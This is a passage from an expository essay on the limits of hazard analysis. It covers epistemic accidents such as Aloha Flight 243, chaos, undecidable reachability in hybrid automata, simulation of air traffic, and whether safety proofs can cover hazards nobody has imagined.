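- For every model, there is some hazard that it omits.
- There is some hazard that every model omits.

The earlier example with numbered nodes shows the difference. Each model may miss a link that runs through a node it leaves out, but every link appears in at least one model.

Cilliers and Dekker's argument supports at most the claim that every model omits some hazard. This is a reason to expect surprises, though what a model omits need not be dangerous. To show that the same hazard is missing from every model, they would need a further argument, such as the biologist Stuart Kauffman's claim that nobody can list all possibilities in advance.

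### Woods on limits

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who helped to found the field of resilience engineering, starts from the limits of systems rather than of descriptions:

1. Every system has finite resources, so it can cope with only a limited range of situations.
2. The world keeps changing, and events will keep falling outside that range.
3. Every system will therefore meet situations that exceed its limits, and it needs some ability to stretch when this happens.

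Woods calls this ability "graceful extensibility".

The main difficulty is that an event can exceed a system's limits without being a surprise. The builders of a sea wall know that a high enough wave will come over it. The tsunami at Fukushima exceeded what the nuclear plant could withstand, but Perrow reports that TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, admitted in 2012 that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

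Woods's conclusion also depends on how long a system operates. Suppose an event beyond a plant's limits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, the chance of such an event occurring at a given plant is about 3 per cent. Among 1,000 such plants, about 30 of these events would be expected over the same period. The claim that some plants will face an event beyond their limits is therefore much safer than the claim that every plant will.

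Woods gives a good reason to prepare for events outside the design, which Leveson also recommends. If nobody has imagined some of those events, his argument supports expecting some surprise. But it provides no way to tell which events could not have been anticipated, and it does not establish that any would be missed by every model.

### Downer on reasonable beliefs that prove false

Downer thinks that Perrow missed a whole class of unavoidable accidents. Perrow treats an accident caused by a single failed component as preventable, at least if engineers test and inspect carefully enough. Downer disagrees:

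1. Engineers cannot test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they rely on theories and on judgments about which conditions matter.
2. Some of these beliefs are false although engineers have good reasons to hold them, and no procedure can infallibly identify the false ones beforehand.
3. Some accidents will therefore happen because a reasonable belief turns out to be false.

Downer calls these "epistemic accidents" and considers them unpredictable and unavoidable. They can happen even in simple systems, such as a panel made of a new composite material, because engineers have less experience of how the composite behaves than they have with aluminium. Epistemic accidents are also likely to recur, because other machines of the same design depend on the same false belief. For instance, metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner in January 1954, and investigators had not found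 the cause when a second Comet broke up that April.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui.

#### What engineers believed about the fuselage

An airliner's skin stretches each time the cabin is pressurised and relaxes when the pressure falls. Repeated stretching causes fatigue, which eventually produces cracks. Two beliefs made engineers confident that cracks in the 737's skin would not lead to disaster.

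They believed that inspectors would find cracks in time, and in particular that cracks around rivet holes could not grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

They also believed that the fuselage would survive even if inspectors missed a crack. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to change direction so that a flap of skin opened and released the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

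Boeing had tested both beliefs. Its engineers pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights planned for the aircraft, and found no major cracks. They also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted.

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains why Flight 243 behaved differently:

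1. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load where two skin panels overlapped, but some of these joints had bonded badly.
2. Moisture entered the gaps and corroded the metal, which separated the panels further.
3. The load shifted from the glue to the rivets. The rivet holes had sharp edges, which concentrated the stress.
4. Small cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets and suddenly joined into one long crack.

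The tear straps could not stop a crack that formed in this way. Boeing's test had not revealed the danger because it repeatedly pressurised a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft had faulty glue, was 19 years old, had made 89,680 flights, and had spent years in warm, salty air.

The belief in safe flapping also made the mistake harder to discover. Engineers assumed that any serious damage to the thin fuselage skin would be obvious, so they left the skin out when they drew up a special inspection programme for older aircraft. Inspecting it might have shown that they were wrong.

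#### Were there earlier warnings?

Downer says that the warnings were visible only in retrospect. The FAA's history and the accident investigators' records contain several:

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Reports of corrosion in the joints appear. Boeing recommends sealing them, which only partly works. |
| 1972 | Boeing stops using this type of joint on new aircraft and recommends inspecting existing ones for corrosion. |
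| 1974 | Reports of tear straps coming unglued begin. Boeing recommends looking for fatigue cracks in the joints, although nobody has yet found one in service. |
| 1981 | A Far Eastern Air Transport 737 breaks up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage. |
| 1987 | After cracks appear in service, Boeing issues an alert that covers all the joints concerned. The FAA makes inspections compulsory for only two of them. |
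| Before the accident | Aloha finds a 7.5-inch crack in another of its 737s, at the same joint that later fails on Flight 243. |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989) that Aloha had "sufficient information" to set up a programme to find and repair the damage. After the accident, inspectors could see signs such as bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in the airline's fleet. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding Flight 243 but did not tell the crew.

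Downer replies that US accident reports conventionally assign blame, that Aloha said it had complied with the FAA's rules, and that real maintenance always looks messier than the official procedures. He also argues that people can look at a crack without knowing what it means. The FAA's account gives him some support, since it describes the history of the joints as widely known but its implications as "not fully understood".

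Whether the accident was foreseeable therefore depends on which part of it one considers. Engineers do not seem to have foreseen that small cracks would join fast enough to defeat the tear straps. But Boeing had foreseen 14 years earlier that the joints might crack, and had recommended inspections before anyone had seen one crack. Finding and repairing those cracks could have prevented the accident, even if no one knew how quickly they would join.

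Confidence in the tear straps was also less justified than the tests suggested. Reports that straps were coming unglued began in 1974. In 1985, a different fail-safe structure failed on a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 because of fatigue cracks from a faulty repair, and 520 people died. These facts did not prove that the 737's straps would fail, but they were reasons to inspect the skin rather than rely on the straps.

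#### How far Downer's argument goes

Downer is right that engineers cannot identify all their false beliefs beforehand, and that some of these beliefs will lead to surprising accidents. But he concludes too quickly that epistemic accidents are unforeseeable because there is no infallible test for false beliefs. Engineers can doubt a belief and take precautions without proof that it is false. Boeing did this when it recommended looking for cracks that nobody had yet found.

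An accident could still be impossible to anticipate if all the evidence available beforehand supported the false belief and nobody had a reason to test it further. Aloha is a weak example because people did have reasons to test the belief further. It also does not support the conclusion that no model could have contained the hazard. The FAA now requires manufacturers to show through full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking of this kind will not occur during an aircraft's planned service life.

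Downer does not count every structural failure as an epistemic accident. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he blames a "simple and preventable" error for the panel that came off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. He argues that epistemic accidents are rare in civil aviation because manufacturers change their designs slowly and have learned from decades of crashes which of their beliefs were false. An industry that builds something very new, or that has had few accidents to learn from, has less of this protection.

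## Unpredictable behaviour and provable limits

Boeing's engineers held a false belief about how the 737's skin would crack, but people may be unable to predict what a system will do even when their model of it is accurate and complete. Tiny differences in the system's starting state may grow, it may have too many states to check, or there may be no algorithm that can answer the question. People may still be able to prove that the system is safe.

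### Small differences that grow

A rule with one variable is enough to show the first difficulty. Let x be the load on a cable, as a fraction of the load that would break it, and suppose (artificially) that the load changes once a second by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x).

A load of exactly 0.75 never changes, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A second cable starts with a load that is larger by 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

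| Step | First cable | Second cable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.514 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

After 33 steps one cable carries three-quarters of its breaking load and the other is almost slack.

If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 doublings, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 0.86, nearly the whole range of x. Measuring the first load ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps, and a forecast 1,000 steps ahead needs about 300 correct decimal places.

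The rule is therefore chaotic, but its behaviour is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since the formula sin²(2ⁿθ) gives the load at step n without a simulation. Prediction is limited because nobody can measure a load to 300 decimal places.

### Too many states to check

Many digital systems have no measurement error, but they can have an enormous number of states. A set of 100 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Engineers call this problem state explosion. It also arose in the train door analysis, where every new yes-or-no variable doubled the number of situations.

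Neural networks have the same difficulty. In a common design, each artificial neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Fifty such neurons can be on or off in up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. This makes it hard to check whether any input in a given range can produce an output in a forbidden range. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a proof that this problem is NP-complete even when the network runs only once. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

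These are worst cases, and many real systems are much easier to check. But even unlimited time would not remove the third difficulty.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A type of yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer this for every program, though particular programs may be easy to judge.

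Safety engineers encounter undecidability in hybrid automata, which model machines that combine digital control with continuous physical change. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, and in each mode its variables change at given rates. For example, the water in a tank might rise by 1 to 3 cm a second with a valve in one position and fall by 2 to 4 cm a second with it in the other. The reachability problem is to determine whether the automaton can ever enter a given state, such as one in which the tank overflows.

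Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, identified where reachability stops being decidable. An algorithm can always decide it if each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed range, the automaton never compares two variables that change at different rates, and it resets a variable whenever its rate changes. But no algorithm can decide reachability for all automata that have ordinary clocks and just one stopwatch, which can pause and resume without being reset.

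The proof, which the full version of 1998 gives in detail, builds a computer out of clocks. The computer has two counters and can add one, subtract one and test for zero, which is enough to make its halting problem undecidable. A clock reading of 2 seconds stands for the number 0, a reading of 1 for the number 1, ½ for 2, ¼ for 3, and so on. Subtracting one therefore means doubling a reading, and the stopwatch makes this possible:

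1. Copy the reading, say ½ second, to the stopwatch and pause it.
2. Let the original clock run on until it shows 4, which takes 3½ seconds.
3. Restart the stopwatch and let it run until 4 seconds have passed since step 1. It gains ½ second and now shows 1.

To add one, the automaton guesses half the reading, doubles the guess and checks that the result matches. An algorithm for reachability could then determine whether the clock computer ever reaches its "halt" mode, which would solve the halting problem.

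The theorem assumes that clocks are exact and that the automaton can run for any length of time. To store the number 100, for example, a clock has to show about 10⁻³⁰ seconds. Mitra's lecture *Reachability analysis* concludes from the theorem that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models. This means that no tool can succeed on every model in the class, but a tool can still succeed on some of them. Henzinger and colleagues report that the program HyTech verified a communication protocol used in Philips audio equipment. For many models, such a program will eventually find a dangerous state if the automaton can reach one, but it may search forever if no such state is reachable.

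### Does noise remove the difficulty?

Real clocks are never exact, so several researchers have asked whether undecidability is a product of unrealistic precision. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) supports this view. Reachability is decidable if it stays the same under infinitely small disturbances, and the paper concludes that undecidability can be seen, somewhat informally, as an artefact of a theory that assumes exactness. However, Blanc (2026) shows in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that, under further conditions, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The known algorithms for such problems can take exponentially long.

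Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, restrict the claims that engineers can make instead of adding noise to the model. Claims must use strict inequalities, such as x > 0, so that they stay true if the values shift very slightly. They prove that a computer can find a proof of every true reachability claim of this kind. Engineers lose little by this restriction, because nobody should rely on a safety claim that is true only at a single exact value. The first cable, for instance, never carries more than 0.8 of its breaking load, but a cable that starts 10⁻¹⁰ higher exceeds that limit by step 30.

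Henzinger and Raskin (2000) had argued the opposite in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*. They rebuilt the clock computer so that each calculation corresponds to a set of slightly different timings, and showed that reachability was still undecidable. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of robustness. Henzinger and Raskin require some tolerance in the timing of events, but allow it to be as small as the construction needs. They note that fixing a smallest unit of time in advance often makes the problem decidable.

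It is also hard to know when the favourable results apply. According to *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012), reachability is decidable for robust hybrid automata, but no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton is robust.

Such proofs can also use unrealistic resources other than precision. Schilling and Zimmermann built a two-counter computer from a neural network that repeatedly receives its own output. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It stores the counters as ordinary whole numbers, so their theorem assumes that these numbers can grow without limit. A real computer gives each number a fixed amount of memory, so the network has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle, though answering it may take far too much computation.

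### Infinite magnets

A theorem from physics seems to come closer to showing that a complete description of a system's parts may not be enough to predict the behaviour of the whole. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) examines the ground state, or lowest-energy arrangement, of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point one of two ways and interact only with their neighbours.

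Gu and colleagues chose the interactions so that successive layers of the ground state record successive steps of a cellular automaton, a system of cells like the Game of Life. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, and the result can affect what proportion of cells are alive in the long run. They then added blocks of magnets that amplify this proportion until it dominates the magnetisation of the whole grid. An algorithm that could always calculate the magnetisation from the interactions would therefore solve undecidable problems about computation.

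The theorem assumes an infinite grid in its exact ground state, with interactions designed to carry out a computation and an external field that sets the first row. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many such grids can be solved in practice and that most scientists consider any finite system computable. They argue that infinite systems are still essential for understanding real systems, because concepts such as phase transitions apply only to infinite ones.

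*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) confirms that a true phase transition, such as a sudden jump in magnetisation, requires an infinite system. A finite magnet instead has a very steep rise, which engineers can measure. A machine made of finite parts can fail at such a rise even though it isn't a true phase transition. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) lists other undecidable questions in physics, including one from 2015 about the energy levels of quantum magnets, which also concerns an infinite system.

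Gu and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that large-scale laws can always be derived from complete microscopic ones. But they do not identify a finite machine with a hazard that nobody could calculate.

### Proving safety without a forecast

The cable's load is unpredictable after about 33 steps, but it is easy to prove that the cable never breaks. The rule can be rewritten as

4x(1 − x) = 1 − (1 − 2x)².

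A square is never negative, so the new load is never more than 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then x and 1 − x are both at least 0, so the new load is also at least 0. A load that starts between 0 and 1 therefore always stays in that range.

The statement "x is between 0 and 1" is an invariant. It is true at the start, and if it is true before a step, it is true after it. The proof covers infinitely many starting loads and any number of steps, without predicting any individual step. It also avoids state explosion, since nobody has to examine the loads individually.

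The range from 0 to 1 is also an over-approximation, a description that deliberately allows more behaviour than the real system has. The first cable only ever carries a load of 0.75, but the range allows any load from 0 to 1. The proof still holds, because showing that everything the range allows is safe also covers what the real system does.

Over-approximation also helps with undecidability, because engineers can replace a hybrid automaton that no algorithm can analyse with a looser one from the decidable class. Henzinger and colleagues note that such replacements can come arbitrarily close to the original.

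Engineers must make sure that the approximation leaves nothing out. In *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017) show that the usual definition of reachability can miss states that a system reaches in finite time. This can happen when a model switches modes infinitely often in a finite period, as an idealised bouncing ball does with ever smaller bounces. A calculation that follows one bounce at a time never gets to the moment when the ball comes to rest. Moggi and colleagues propose a definition that includes every reachable state, and usually some unreachable ones.

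### Where these proofs stop

Someone first has to find the invariant. Suppose the engineers want to show only that the load never becomes negative. This is true for every start between 0 and 1, but it is not an invariant by itself, because a load of 2 is not negative and the rule turns it into −8. The engineers have to think of the stronger statement that the load stays between 0 and 1. That is easy in this example, but in a large system the right statement may involve hundreds of variables, and the undecidability results imply that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is safe.

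An over-approximation can also be too loose. Suppose a computer starts with x and 1 − x each between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two ranges as if they were unrelated. The resulting range for 4x(1 − x) is 0 to 4, and after another step it is −48 to 16. Both ranges are correct, since they contain every real load, but neither rules out a broken cable. They are too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that x and 1 − x cannot both be large. The rewritten rule accounts for this and gives the exact range, 0 to 1. So when a loose model allows a dangerous state, engineers cannot tell from that result alone whether the danger is real.

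The most important limit is that a proof covers only the properties written into it. Rushby illustrated this with his unwritten property S. The second cable never carries more than its breaking load, but its load swings from almost full to almost zero within a second. Repeated swings of that size could break the cable through metal fatigue, and the proof would still be correct because it does not cover fatigue.

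### What simulated air traffic revealed

Simulation can help when analysts have identified a danger but cannot list all the ways it might arise. Air traffic researchers have used it to look for unknown emergent risks in operations that did not yet exist. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) describe two such studies in *Emergent Behaviour*.

Both used agent-based models, in which each pilot, controller and technical system is a separate agent that perceives part of its surroundings and acts on them. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs the model many times with random variations in timing and performance. If there are C crashes in N runs, the estimated chance of a crash is C/N per run.

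Crashes are so rare that their probability is hard to estimate by simulating flights directly. Pilots and controllers take 10 to 100 actions per flight hour, while mid-air collisions may happen once in a billion flight hours. The researchers therefore split the path to a collision into intermediate events and estimated the chance of each, given the one before. If a collision required four such events, each with a chance of 1 in 100, multiplying those chances would give 1 in 100 million, with no need to simulate hundreds of millions of flights.

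One study simulated taxiing aircraft crossing a runway that other aircraft were using for take-off. If two aircraft started to use the runway at once, an alerting system warned the controller, who could then warn the pilots. Analysts using fault trees and event trees (which work forward from an initial event) had concluded that the system would reduce the risk significantly, but in the simulations it made little difference. Usually, one of the pilots had already seen the other aircraft and begun to react by the time the controller could pass on the warning. When neither pilot had noticed, the alert or the response to it often came too late.

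*Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation* (Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues, 2013) reports that earlier simulations of the same operation, including some with human participants, had not shown how little protection the alerting system added. The experts had already listed the hazard, since the system existed to prevent it, but they had not foreseen this result. However, the researchers had built the delays and reactions that explain it into the model.

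The other study examined free flight, a proposal to let pilots keep their own aircraft apart with the help of onboard computers. Researchers had argued since the 1990s about whether this could be safe in heavy traffic. Blom and a colleague modelled five agents for each aircraft (the aircraft itself, its guidance system, its separation computer and two pilots), along with shared communications and the environment. They simulated two layers of the design. In one, aircraft exchanged planned routes and revised them until none conflicted. In the other, aircraft made short-term course changes to resolve any remaining conflicts.

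With three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005, aircraft came dangerously close much less often than in UK airspace at the time of the comparison. Raising the traffic to six times the 2005 level caused no sudden breakdown of the kind seen on crowded roads. Errors of up to 60 knots in the wind forecast made the results only slightly worse. The short-term layer coped with uncertainty better than its designers had expected, but only while the planning layer worked properly, so this beneficial emergent behaviour depended on the two layers working together.

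These studies show that simulation can find interactions that experts have not listed. Blom and colleagues point out that analysts don't need to write down every possible sequence of events beforehand, as event trees require. They can start from a simulated crash and look back at what led to it. However, somebody has to define a crash before the computer can count one. Foguelman, Henning and colleagues (2020) observe in *EB-DEVS* that researchers often try to identify emergent properties after a simulation run has finished, so people may overlook an unfamiliar danger in the results.

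The model still limits what a simulation can reveal. Blom and colleagues report the percentage of hazards that each part of an air traffic model can represent. The part that represents the most, 41.4 per cent, covers cases where people or machines have different information about the situation and cannot detect the difference. For instance, a pilot told to climb to 31,000 feet may hear 32,000 and enter that in the flight computer, while the controller still expects 31,000. The part covering failures and settings of technical systems represents 19.9 per cent, and the part covering basic human errors represents 18.0 per cent. Like the comparisons of STPA with older methods, these percentages cover only hazards that somebody has listed.

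Blom and colleagues treat unmodelled hazards as a source of error. In their procedure, analysts identify differences between the model and reality, estimate how likely each one is, and adjust the calculated risk. This can correct for a known hazard that was left out of the simulation, but it gives no figure for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

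## Whether a model can cover hazards nobody imagined

A simulation cannot quantify a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a proof can sometimes rule one out because it can cover every behaviour within a stated range, including behaviour that no analyst has listed. The hazards a proof misses depend on the analysts' assumptions about the world and on which variables and kinds of event the model can represent.

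### World, specification and requirement

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a requirement, a specification and knowledge of the world fit together. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not merely the most important thing but "the only thing". Their formula is

W, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from W and S together.

- R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world, such as "the aircraft stops on the runway".
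- S is the specification of the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that it must give programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.
- W is a set of assumptions about the world, which should be true whatever the machine does.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

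At Warsaw, S was the spoiler logic, and W included its assumption about the weight on the legs and the speed of the wheels. The machine satisfied S throughout the landing, but W was false for nine seconds. A proof of R from W and S would still have been valid, but it would not have shown whether R held during that landing.

### A braking proof

Suppose two cars travel in one lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 20 metres apart. The car in front may slow down at any rate up to 8 metres per second per second, steadily or in jerks, but it does not reverse. Half a second after it starts to slow, a controller in the car behind applies full braking, which slows that car by 8 metres per second per second. The requirement is that the cars never touch.

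1. The worst that the car in front can do is brake at 8 from the start. Gentler or later braking would leave it further ahead at every moment.
2. In that case it travels 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres before it stops.
3. The car behind travels 15 metres in the first half second and then another 56.25 metres.
4. It started 20 metres behind, so it stops 5 metres short. It is never the slower of the two, so the gap is smallest at the end, and the cars do not touch before then either.

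The proof covers braking for a deer, braking twice, and infinitely many other patterns. Nobody had to list them, because the range from 0 to 8 is an over-approximation of what drivers do.

But the model has no variable for road friction. Suppose the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the car in front is still on dry road and brakes at 8. They collide after about 2.4 seconds, with the car behind travelling 16 metres per second faster. The proof contains no mistake, but the model treats every road as dry.

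The analysts can fix this by letting the braking of the car behind vary as well. They don't need to list the causes of poor grip.

| What the model allows | Distance the car behind needs to stop | Distance the car in front is sure to travel | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car behind always brakes at 8 | 71 m | 56 m | 15 m |
| The car behind brakes at 2 or better | 240 m | 56 m | 184 m |
| As above, and a motionless object may appear in the lane | 240 m | 0 m | 240 m |

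The second row covers ice, oil, wet leaves, worn tyres and anything else that weakens braking, whether or not anyone has thought of it, as long as the deceleration is at least 2. This requires a gap of more than six seconds' driving, which few motorists would leave.

The analysts cannot keep widening the range, because if the brakes may fail altogether, no gap can be proved safe. Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow (2016), in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor*, note that rare physical events make guaranteed safety impossible for systems of this kind. They give the example of a car already near its limits that meets unexpected ice, where no electronic stability system could guarantee safety. Every useful proof therefore excludes some behaviour, and somebody has to decide what to exclude.

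A model sometimes contains a clue to a variable it omits. For example, a reviewer who asked when brakes achieve a deceleration of 8 would soon think of friction. A one-lane model contains no such clue to a lorry pulling out of a side road, because nothing in it refers to the side of the road.

### Conditions without end

Several writers have argued that no vocabulary would be enough, however carefully the analysts chose it.

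The computer scientist John McCarthy called this difficulty the qualification problem when he encountered it while trying to give computers common sense. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and it is always possible to think of another condition. McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing prevents the crossing unless it has information to the contrary, and letting it withdraw its conclusion later. People plan in much the same way. For a safety case, though, a conclusion that may have to be withdrawn is worth less than a proof.

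Hempel found a similar gap in physics. In 1948 he and Oppenheim had treated a prediction as a deduction from laws and prior conditions. In *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) argued that such deductions usually also need the premise that nothing else interferes. If someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism predicts that they will settle into a straight line. They won't if there is another strong magnet nearby or a draught in the room. If the magnet broke at a high temperature, the pieces may not be magnetic at all. The theory does not rule out these disturbances, so the physicist has to assume they are absent.

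Hempel called this assumption a proviso. It asserts that no factor affects the outcome in the case at hand except those already taken into account. He contrasted it with the rule that one should use all the available evidence. Analysts can check whether they have followed that rule because it covers only what they know, but a proviso also covers factors they don't know about.

Probabilities do not remove the need for it. No theory of magnetism covers how often people leave windows open, so the theory cannot support a claim that the halves line up 95 per cent of the time. The same objection applies to an engineer adding a percentage to W for "anything else".

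Physicists do discover some violations. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suspected an unknown planet and found Neptune. They could look for it because the theory already covered the pull of one body on another. But when Wilhelm Röntgen saw a fluorescent screen glow in 1895 near an electrical discharge tube he had covered in black card, physicists had to accept a new kind of radiation, X-rays, to explain it. Hempel thought that scientists ordinarily search only for the kinds of disturbance that accepted theories include. Hazard analysts do the same, mostly for good reason, since nobody can check for an influence without some idea of how it works.

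The philosophers John Earman and John Roberts reply that the problem left after clearing up the confusions is scientific rather than philosophical. This is a fair answer to a worry about the logic of theories, but it is less help to safety engineers, who still have to find out which factors matter before the machine goes into service.

Hempel's own discussion contains a more useful reply, which is that a proviso can cover every possible disturbance without naming any. In Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and "force" means the total force on a body. For two stars orbiting each other, an astronomer can therefore state the proviso in the theory's own terms, by asserting that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. Hempel adds that anyone who calculates the total must still assume they have counted every force. But an engineer often doesn't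 need to calculate the total from its causes, and may only need to measure it or set a limit on it, as the braking proof does by allowing any deceleration down to 2.

### New uses for old parts

Hempel's physicist leaves a factor out of a description, but Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that in evolution nobody could list all the relevant variables in advance, because evolution keeps adding new ones. In one of their examples, water got into the lungs of some fish, and a sac that held both air and water could evolve into a swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a steady depth. A worm or bacterium might then evolve to live only in swim bladders. A list of places to live would not have included swim bladders before they existed.

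Kauffman's *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) makes the point with a screwdriver:

1. The number of uses of a screwdriver is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order in which someone could work through them.
3. So no procedure can list them all, or be relied on to find the next one.

If this is right, no procedure can list all the ways people might misuse a machine or all the unexpected functions a part might end up serving.

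The first premise rests mostly on intuition. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every new function that existing human organs might acquire in the next three million years, and report that everybody says no. That answer is probably right, but agreement doesn't prove it. They also restrict their thesis to evolution, and accept that physics may explain how an existing heart works. An aircraft in service is more like that heart than like an evolving lineage of fish. But its owners can still find new uses for it, as customers did when they took rental cars with anti-theft devices onto ferries.

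The larger gap in the argument is that a model can cover cases without listing them. The earlier proof about a cable covers every starting load between 0 and 1, even though nobody can list all the numbers in that range. Similarly, if a screwdriver's shaft can bear a certain bending load, that limit applies whether somebody is opening a paint tin or propping up a window. The argument does weaken a safety case that considers only a list of expected uses.

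### Describing what somebody has not thought of

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to model how people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that might happen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would forbid the driveway he wanted. Hart did not know that the rules forbade it, and he did not know that he did not know, because the question had never crossed his mind.

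The usual model starts with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the city forbids the driveway. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that event E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which the person is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

- **Plausibility.** A person who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
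- **KU introspection.** Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E in particular, though they may know that they are unaware of something.
- **AU introspection.** A person who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Most models add a condition called necessitation, which requires people to know whatever is true in every state. It seems harmless, but the four conditions together rule out unawareness:

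1. Suppose that somebody is unaware of E. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, they therefore do not know that they do not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, nobody knows U(E) in any state. "Not knowing U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the same event as Ω.
4. So this person does not know Ω. Necessitation requires everyone to know Ω, so the person cannot exist.

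Economists can replace necessitation with the condition that people who know one thing also know whatever it implies. This hardly helps, because anyone who is unaware of something then knows nothing.

A second theorem weakens necessitation further, assuming only that someone who is aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if the city forbids the driveway, the city forbids the driveway". Under this assumption, a person in a standard model who is unaware of even one statement is unaware of all of them. A model is standard here if every statement is either true or false in every state, and what a person knows about a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

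A risk calculation whose probabilities add up to one over a fixed list of outcomes has the same structure. It can represent analysts' uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but not their failure to think of an outcome. If they suspect the list is incomplete, they can add an entry for "something else", but that doesn't identify what is missing.

The theorem is about how to describe unawareness, and it does not show that any hazard is beyond everyone's imagination. Fritz and Lederman dispute even its narrower conclusion in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), arguing that Dekel and colleagues do not establish that standard models fail. They distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why standard models could not represent two of them.

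Dekel and colleagues themselves sketch a solution that allows states in which some statements are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds a full theory of this kind, with a separate set of states for each vocabulary. In the braking example, a vocabulary with "the car in front brakes hard" and "the road is icy" gives four states. A vocabulary with only the first statement gives two, and "the road is icy" is neither true nor false in either of them. A driver who considers only those two states is unaware of ice, and all three original conditions hold.

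Their theory also covers people who are unaware of different things. In one example, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of an invention that would raise the firm's value, while a potential buyer is aware of the invention but not of the lawsuit. Neither can express "there will be a lawsuit or an invention", because that requires a vocabulary at least as rich as both of theirs. A tyre specialist and an expert on wing lift could be in the same position before a safety review, which is a good reason to have them discuss hazards together.

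Whoever sets up such a model must already have the larger vocabulary. An analyst can use the model to describe what a colleague is unaware of, but not to find a term that nobody involved has.

### Naming the hazard but not the scenario

The arguments about endless conditions and endless uses apply mainly to causal scenarios, which far outnumber hazards. Many of the ways a machine can injure someone depend on a few physical quantities, such as the speed of a collision, the temperature of a surface, or a dose of radiation or poison. A cut-out that disconnects a heater at 60 degrees works whether the overheating comes from a faulty thermostat, a blocked vent or a cat asleep on the grille, even if its designer foresaw the hazard but none of these causes.

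Leveson starts with hazards for a similar reason, and the relief valves on steam boilers worked on the same principle. This approach is the best reply to the claim that nobody can anticipate the unimagined, because nobody has to imagine it.

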